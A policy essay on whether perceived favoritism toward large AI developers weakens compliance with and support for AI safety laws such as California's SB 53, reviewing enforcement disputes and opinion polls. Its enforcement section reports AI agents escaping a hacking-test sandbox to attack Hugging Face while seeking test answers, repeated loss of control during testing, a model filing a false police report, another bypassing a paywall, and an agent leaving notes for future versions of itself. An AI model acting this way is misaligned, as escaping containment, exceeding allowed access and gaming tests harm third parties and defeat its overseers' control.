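# Perceived Favoritism toward Large AI Developers and the Legitimacy of AI Oversight

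## The question and the terms it needs

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write safety rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These rules depend heavily on cooperation. Officials see little of what happens inside an AI company, so much of what they know comes from the company's own reports and from employees who speak up. The rules also last only while voters and legislators want them. Perceived favoritism is the belief that lawmakers or regulators exempt a firm, punish it too lightly or listen to it more than to others because of its size or connections. This belief can change behavior whether or not it is correct.

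In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. OpenAI denied the charge (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Ten months later, no penalty under that law appears to have followed. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but over a different incident. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the complaint as based on general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

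If people conclude from cases like this one that the largest developers escape rules that bind everyone else, do firms and citizens become less willing to obey AI safety rules, or less willing to support them? Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whatever the motive. Support means wanting a rule to exist or to be stricter, as people show in surveys, votes or campaigning. The two need separate answers because the same belief can lower compliance and raise support. A startup founder who reads an article about the OpenAI case may decide that careful safety paperwork is not worth the effort, while a voter who reads the same article may decide that California needs a tougher law. A survey in which people say they distrust AI oversight is not enough to answer either question, since a person can lose faith in a regulator and still want it to have more power.

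### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The three laws that matter most here all place their heaviest duties on large developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models and exceed the laws' size thresholds.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

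SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law fixes the topics a framework must address but leaves most of the content to the company. The company may change the framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company is therefore bound largely by its own promises, so a dispute over the framework's wording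 can become a dispute over whether the company broke the law.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it.

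New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to a copy. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million but is stricter on some points. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to believe so. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running the scheme. The act does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

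Under the European Union's AI Act, *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 55* adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the model, including adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The test does not consider revenue, so a small company with an enormous model has extra duties that a giant with a modest model does not.

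The maximum European fines are also much larger. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and a smaller percentage for a larger company, though penalties for several violations could add up.

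The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the act's main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems but left these powers unchanged, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24.

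### Legitimacy and fair procedure

Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make and enforce rules, and that people therefore ought to obey them. It differs from agreement, since an engineer may think a 72-hour reporting deadline is pointless and still meet it because she accepts that New York is entitled to set one. Philosophers also use the word to mean that an authority actually has that right, but here it refers only to what people believe.

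Procedural justice is how fair people judge an authority's process for making and enforcing decisions to be, apart from whether they like the result. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich divide that judgment into decision-making, which covers whether people have a voice and whether the authority is neutral, and treatment, which covers whether the authority shows respect and earns trust. *Perceived Fairness and Regulatory Policy*, an OECD working paper that draws on many studies from different countries and policy settings, concludes that citizens who feel an agency has treated them fairly are more likely to accept its decisions and comply with them. It also finds that people react very negatively when they discover that an agency only pretended to be fair.

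Those findings concern people's own dealings with government, so they apply only partly to AI oversight. Most voters will never deal with an AI regulator and can judge its fairness only by how it treats others. A corporation deciding whether to delay a product launch may also reason differently from a citizen.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal, in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. Each rule is easiest to see when it is broken, and the examples below are hypothetical.

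| Rule | What it asks for | A breach in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for all persons and over time | A regulator pursues a small developer over a late incident report and ignores an equally late one from a large developer |
| Bias suppression | Decision-makers keep out self-interest and fixed preconceptions | An official who hopes to work for a developer decides whether to investigate it |
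| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information | A regulator clears a model after reading only the company's press release |
| Correctability | People can get a wrong decision reversed | A firm has no way to appeal when a regulator miscounts its training compute |
| Representativeness | The process reflects the concerns of all affected groups | Legislators consult three large developers on a bill and no one who uses their models |
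| Ethicality | The process respects basic moral standards | Investigators trick an employee into handing over private messages |

Favoritism breaks both the consistency rule and the bias suppression rule. An overworked agency that checks whichever reports happen to reach the top of the pile treats firms inconsistently without favoring anyone. An agency shows favoritism when it treats a firm differently because of the firm's size or connections, and that reason is the bias. Outsiders can often observe the inconsistency but mostly have to guess the reason for it.

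### Four kinds of unequal treatment

People who complain that big AI companies get special treatment may have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The most visible kind of exemption is one written into the law's text. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, and the RAISE Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. Neither exemption favors the largest companies as such. Under a less familiar clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Any benefit goes to the developers that win such contracts.

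Weak enforcement, which leaves the law's text intact but the violator unpunished, is much harder to establish. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and anonymized annual summaries begin only in 2027. So an observer who sees no penalty cannot tell whether the office is going easy on a company, is still collecting evidence, or has decided that the company did nothing wrong. There are decent reasons for this secrecy, including trade secrets and security, but it also leaves plenty of room for suspicion.

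Privileged influence over drafting comes earlier, while legislators are still writing the rules. At its extreme, it becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law serves the firms it should control. Late changes to SB 53 reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. New York made a similar cut to its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Capture could explain these changes, but so could ordinary bargaining over a contested bill. The industry was also divided over SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, among the supporters, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber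 of Progress among the opponents, and several other business groups as opposed unless the bill was amended.

Treating large developers more harshly than others is also unequal treatment. Tiered rules put heavier duties on larger firms or more capable models. All three laws are tiered, and California's legislators said they wanted, in part, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". On paper, the largest developers therefore face more AI safety rules than anyone else. That does not refute the suspicion of favoritism, because regulators may not enforce a demanding law.

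### Whose reaction matters

Large developers have the most rules to follow, and they watch one another. A company that follows a burdensome safety framework may stop if a rival ignores its own without consequence. This is contingent compliance, which means obeying a rule only as long as others seem to obey it or to suffer for breaking it. The favored company, by contrast, may grow careless because it expects no penalty, which has little to do with its sense of fairness.

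Smaller firms, and deployers that build products on other companies' models, mostly fall outside the heaviest duties, but their cooperation still matters. They depend on large developers for information about the models they use, and the European Commission has opened a channel for them to report suspected violations by model providers. A firm has little reason to use the channel if it expects the regulator to side with the large developer.

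The same is largely true of employees who might report violations, though they have more at stake personally. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions make it safer to speak up, but they don't help an employee who believes that the attorney general will never act against her employer.

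Voters have no duties under any of these laws, so the question for them is only whether they support the laws. They influence whether legislators keep a law, tighten it or let it lapse.

### Four views

One view is that favoritism makes people less willing to obey, because those who think an authority plays favorites stop feeling obliged to follow its rules. Others hold that firms respond to profit and penalties, so compliance comes mainly from deterrence (the likelihood and severity of punishment), and beliefs about fairness add little. A third view is that favoritism increases support for stricter rules, because people angry at a privileged company want it regulated. Finally, some argue that different rules for different firms can be fair, as long as the differences are based on risk or resources and not on connections.

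## How regulators have treated large AI developers

The enforcement record supports only part of the belief in favoritism. No regulator appears to have penalized a large developer under a law written for AI safety, although the Midas Project has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. State attorneys general have repeatedly sued OpenAI under older, general laws, and OpenAI complains that California is treating it more harshly than its rivals. Nobody has the data to determine whether size or connections explain any of this.

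### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI introduced on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities and commits the company to safeguards. A high rating means OpenAI thinks a model could help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if someone automates it or uses it at scale.

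According to the Midas Project, that rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group argued that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that its critics were misreading the framework. As Nolan reports, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

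This defense has weak points. OpenAI offered the clarification with the release, although it could have amended the framework beforehand. It also admitted that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", which is in tension with the company's position, though a product description is not a measurement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said he did not find the framework ambiguous.

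Developers often write their safety plans vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared these plans, found that every provider scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. It also found that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A law that binds companies to their own plans gives an advantage to any company that writes loosely. OpenAI may have benefited from this without any official doing it a favor.

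In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models used at large scale inside the company, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. The company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger and take the precautions specified for that tier.

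On September 14 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its three major releases since then: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The reports published with the models had no sections on the four categories and did not mention the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, stressed how little the law demands: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

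OpenAI again said it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under the older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

That reply does not fully answer the allegation. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so an evaluation under it cannot replace the missing tier. The September allegation is also easier to check than the one from February, because it requires checking whether a published report contains a tier rather than measuring a model's autonomy. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for all four categories. OpenAI could have said that it assigned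 the tiers internally without publishing them, but it does not say so in the statements Forlini quotes.

Neither allegation appears to have led to a finding or a penalty. This is the best evidence of weak enforcement in California, but it is thin. When the first allegation appeared in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so one may have begun without the public knowing.

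### An attack outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets.

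SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, but only outside an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

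The gap also applied to companies other than OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. In an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline on August 7, Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company. In practice, the gap equally benefits all companies that test the most dangerous models, though most of these companies are large.

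Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also have required annual outside audits. Without that requirement, OpenAI could set the terms on which anyone examined the incident. It let the research groups METR and Redwood Research look at only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked. Newsom's veto is consistent with industry influence, but also with his stated concern that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public false confidence.

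On August 21, OpenAI asked California to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the new duty to cover only events in which a model could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify.

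Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. He told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and indictments or sanctions would eventually follow. The comparison fits the harm but not the intent. The federal computer crime law he cited punishes intentional intrusion, and OpenAI had instructed its models to hack inside a test, not to break into another company.

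### California's investigation and lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office also said that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued on November 16, four months after the attack.

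The suit rests on two general statutes, both cited in the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code deals with public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares.

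The caption does not list SB 53, but the law could still matter to the case because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta, however, mainly accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. He also accuses the company of failing to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what the Midas Project alleged under SB 53. He could have tried to use the new law, but may have judged that the older statutes, which California courts have interpreted for decades, gave him a safer case.

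According to the state's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

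California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, with the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC named in the suit. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both of them, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, any orders on how it tests its models may matter more than the penalties.

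### OpenAI's claim that California singled it out

OpenAI answered with its own charge of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). In Leventhal's terms, the company was accusing the state of breaking the consistency rule. This reverses the usual complaint about favoritism, because a large developer is saying the law has been applied to it too harshly.

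The objection that California singled out one company has some merit. Besides the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta, an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to vote-count data in Georgia. Both incidents appear in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In that private lawsuit, prepared only days before California's, four nonprofit groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta uses, so the statute did not require him to sue only one company.

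But Pusateri's answer addresses only part of the state's case. Even if every lab struggles to control its models, one lab may monitor them worse or describe its precautions less honestly than the others. Bonta needs evidence about a particular company's conduct and statements. He says he has such evidence about OpenAI, and that the company obstructed his inquiry. A regulator who starts with the company that has the most serious known incident and the least cooperative lawyers is choosing on grounds other than size or connections.

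Bonta said at a business conference on September 30 that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The charge that the state singled out OpenAI would be much stronger if investigators found comparable conduct at Anthropic or Meta and the state did nothing.

OpenAI can also cite the changes it promised after the attack: more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning, according to Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. Those changes might persuade a court to order less, but they do not show whether the company's earlier assurances were true.

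### Florida and the other states

Florida had sued OpenAI months earlier, on June 1, 2026, over harm to ChatGPT users. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The suit has ten counts, names five OpenAI entities and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which goes further than California's suit.

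Uthmeier's office had already begun a criminal investigation after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* described that investigation as ongoing. The civil suit still appears to be pending, so it has not yet led to a penalty.

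*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot by November. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, demanding that it preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left for future versions of itself. They also warned that the company might have broken state and federal law.

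These actions are strong evidence against the idea that officials are afraid to confront the largest AI companies. They are weaker evidence of how officials would enforce AI safety rules, because the states rely mainly on consumer protection and nuisance law, which applies to any business, and most of the lawsuits concern what a chatbot told its users. A developer could reasonably expect legal trouble if its product harms a child but none if it omits a section of a safety report.

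### Memphis, Brussels and the Pentagon

The case that looks most like lenient treatment concerns air pollution. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began powering a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that had no air permit. The Shelby County Health Department said temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the civil rights group NAACP, disputed that reading and counted as many as 35 turbines at the site. In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

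The company therefore ran its equipment first and got permission later. Residents could easily see this as a favor to a rich investor. To show that it was, they would need to know whether the department had interpreted the exemption as generously for a small factory with rented turbines.

Delays in the European Union have been more even-handed. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies to companies of any size, as did the one-year wait before the European Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office's requests for information in August were only an early step toward a possible finding or fine, so it is too soon to tell whether the office will be strict with large companies.

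Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a counterexample to favoritism toward large AI developers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

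In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. If the California court is right, the government punished a very large developer for what it said. A company's relations with those in power, which can hurt or help it, would then matter at least as much as its size.

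Sorted by the four kinds of unequal treatment, the cases look like this:

| Kind | Cases | Explanations other than favoritism |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption in the law's text | SB 53's reporting gap for safety tests; the EU's postponed high-risk duties | Legislators did not foresee such an attack; the EU delay covers firms of every size |
| Weak enforcement | No known penalty after the Midas Project's allegations; the Memphis turbines | Disputed wording or a confidential investigation; a general reading of the permit rules |
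| Privileged influence over drafting | The replacement of SB 1047 by the milder SB 53 | Ordinary bargaining, or the governor's own objections |
| Harsher treatment | California's suit against OpenAI alone; Florida's suit; Anthropic's designation | Stronger evidence against OpenAI; the government's security argument against Anthropic |

### What a fair test would compare

A list of large companies that escaped punishment cannot establish favoritism, because small companies escape punishment too, usually without anyone noticing. The Midas Project and reporters at Fortune read OpenAI's safety reports closely because OpenAI is so important. Few people would read the reports of a startup with 20 employees as closely.

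Uneven press coverage can make a regulator that treats all firms alike seem to protect large ones. Suppose a regulator punishes one violation in five, whatever the size of the firm, and the press reports 50 violations by large firms and 5 by small ones. Readers will then learn of 40 unpunished violations by large firms and only 4 by small firms.

A fair test of favoritism would compare similar violations by small and large firms under the same rule and the same regulator. For each violation, researchers would need to know how serious it was, how strong the evidence was, whether the firm had offended before and whether it cooperated. They would also need the cases that the regulator dropped. If large firms still received fewer or lighter penalties than small ones after accounting for these differences, favoritism would be a plausible explanation. Evidence of improper contact between the firm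 and the officials who decided the case would strengthen that explanation.

No one appears to have such data for AI safety rules. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's law has not taken effect. Even years of Californian cases would not permit the most obvious comparison, between fines for large and small developers, because only large frontier developers can be fined under SB 53. A small developer that ignored the law would go unfined whatever the attorney general's preferences.

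Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Meta would be more practical, and it would test OpenAI's claim that California singled it out. It could not test whether regulators favor large firms over small ones, since all three are large. The number of incidents each company has disclosed would also be a poor starting point. Companies decide what to publish about most failures in testing, so the company that discloses the most may simply be the most candid.

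Europe offers a better prospect for testing for favoritism, because Article 53 of the AI Act places the same basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from a partial exemption for open-source models. Once the AI Office has decided enough cases, researchers could compare how it handles a missing copyright policy at a small company and at a large one, but only if the office published its decisions to close cases as well as its fines.

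## What the public believes about that treatment

Many people already suspect that governments put technology companies first, although nobody has the data to show whether regulators favor large AI developers. In one poll, 54 percent of American voters expressed some version of this suspicion, as did 84 percent of British adults in another. Both polls asked about influence over policy, but no pollster seems to have asked whether regulators would punish a small AI company for something they would let a large one get away with.

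### Polls on influence and enforcement

The American poll that comes closest to measuring perceived favoritism is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters on December 17–19, 2025 which of two statements came closer to their view. Fifty-four percent chose the statement that the Trump administration was "too close to Big Tech" and often put the companies' interests first. Another 26 percent said it was not too close and did what was best for the country, and 20 percent were not sure.

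In the same poll, 49 percent said Big Tech benefits most when the president makes AI policies, and only 3 percent named small businesses. This is close to a comparison of large and small companies, but a policy can help large companies most without anyone intending it. Cheaper electricity, for example, gives the most help to the companies that use the most.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on June 18–19 why AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry. Forty-three percent said the companies mainly wanted to help themselves by getting rules that "favor established players and block competition". Only 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent said they were unsure or knew too little to judge. The polling firm sponsored the survey itself, according to Verasight's *Americans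 want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

The answer that 43 percent chose combines two ideas, so someone who thinks companies are selfish but has never wondered whether rules favor established ones would probably still choose it. The question is also about what companies ask for, not what they get. A respondent could believe that OpenAI proposes self-serving rules and that legislators ignore them.

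In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, surveyed 1,928 adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), the institute's associate director, reports in *Great (public) expectations* that 84 percent were concerned that the government would put "the needs of the technology sector" before those of the public when it regulates AI. Respondents could have been concerned about this without believing that it was already happening.

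The closest polling on weak enforcement comes from continental Europe, where YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Spain on June 5–16, 2025, for two campaign groups, People vs Big Tech and WeMove Europe. It asked whether European enforcement of laws on the influence and power of Big Tech was too relaxed, too strict or about right. According to People vs Big Tech's *Large majority of French, German and Spanish public back tough EU stance* (2025), 47 percent of respondents in Germany, 42 percent in France and 38 percent in Spain said it was too relaxed. No more than 7 percent in any country said it was too strict. Because the question concerned laws aimed at Big Tech, the results do not show whether respondents think small companies are treated more harshly.

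One participant in the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a public discussion group run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought large technology companies might find penalties insignificant, according to Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted*. A regulator could cause this problem even while treating every company equally, because a $1 million fine that ruins a startup barely affects a very rich company.

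YouGov asked a broader question in a poll of 1,275 U.S. adults on July 6–13, 2026. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports that 71 percent said large technology companies have too much power and 2 percent said they have too little. The Little Tech Association, an industry group that wants checks on the largest companies, commissioned the poll. The result is hard to interpret as a belief about regulators, because people may think Google has too much power simply because it decides which websites they see, whatever they think of how the government treats it.

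### Trust is a different belief

Most other polls measure trust. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026. When asked about the development of data centers, 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59 percent said the same of the national government.

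The public rates American politicians little better on AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults that the polling center AP-NORC conducted on September 24–28, 2026. In that survey, 39 percent said neither major party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of the issue.

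Distrusting a company, distrusting the government and believing that a company escapes the rules are separate attitudes. A nurse may distrust OpenAI with her patients' data and still expect California to win its lawsuit against the company. Her brother may distrust California's government because he thinks the lawsuit is a publicity stunt and officials are too harsh on OpenAI. A startup founder may respect both OpenAI and the attorney general, yet believe that large companies get off lightly because the state will drop difficult cases against companies with enough money to fight for years.

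The British survey offers some evidence that people can hold one of these beliefs without the other. Parker reports that 51 percent did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, compared with the 84 percent who were concerned about the government's priorities. If everyone answered both questions, at least 33 percent were concerned about the government's priorities without saying they distrusted the companies.

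People can also believe that AI companies face too few rules without believing that any one company is exempt from them. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), described Trump's policy as "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She was complaining about leniency toward the whole industry, including startups.

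The term "Big Tech" adds another uncertainty, because respondents may not be thinking of AI developers. In a different question, Verasight gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of "AI companies", and Amazon, Google and Meta as examples of "Big Technology Companies". A respondent who uses the words this way could think Washington favors Big Tech but have no opinion about OpenAI, which is at the center of most disputes over AI safety rules.

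### How wording changes the result

One word in a survey question may considerably change how much Americans appear to trust their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data, includes two surveys on this from 2025. The polling company Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI *responsibly*, and 31 percent of Americans said they did, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries surveyed. The Pew Research Center asked whether people trusted their government to regulate it *effectively*, and 44 percent of Americans said they did. In the Ipsos survey, a share of 44 percent would have put the United States above Canada, Britain and France.

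The two adverbs mean different things, since a government could efficiently enforce rules that it wrote to favor its friends. But the wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap, because the two organizations surveyed different people. Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its American panel by randomly sampling home addresses.

The answer options offered can matter even more. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an American survey program, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and let people answer "not sure". According to Stanford HAI, 41 percent said "not far enough" and more than a third were not sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. It found that 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 1 percent were unsure. The question's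 published wording lists only "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount".

Many undecided Americans probably choose a side when a pollster doesn't offer them a "not sure" option. The two questions did differ, since one was about the future and the other about the past. Opinion may also have hardened in the year between the surveys, but it is unlikely that nearly all the undecided made up their minds in that time.

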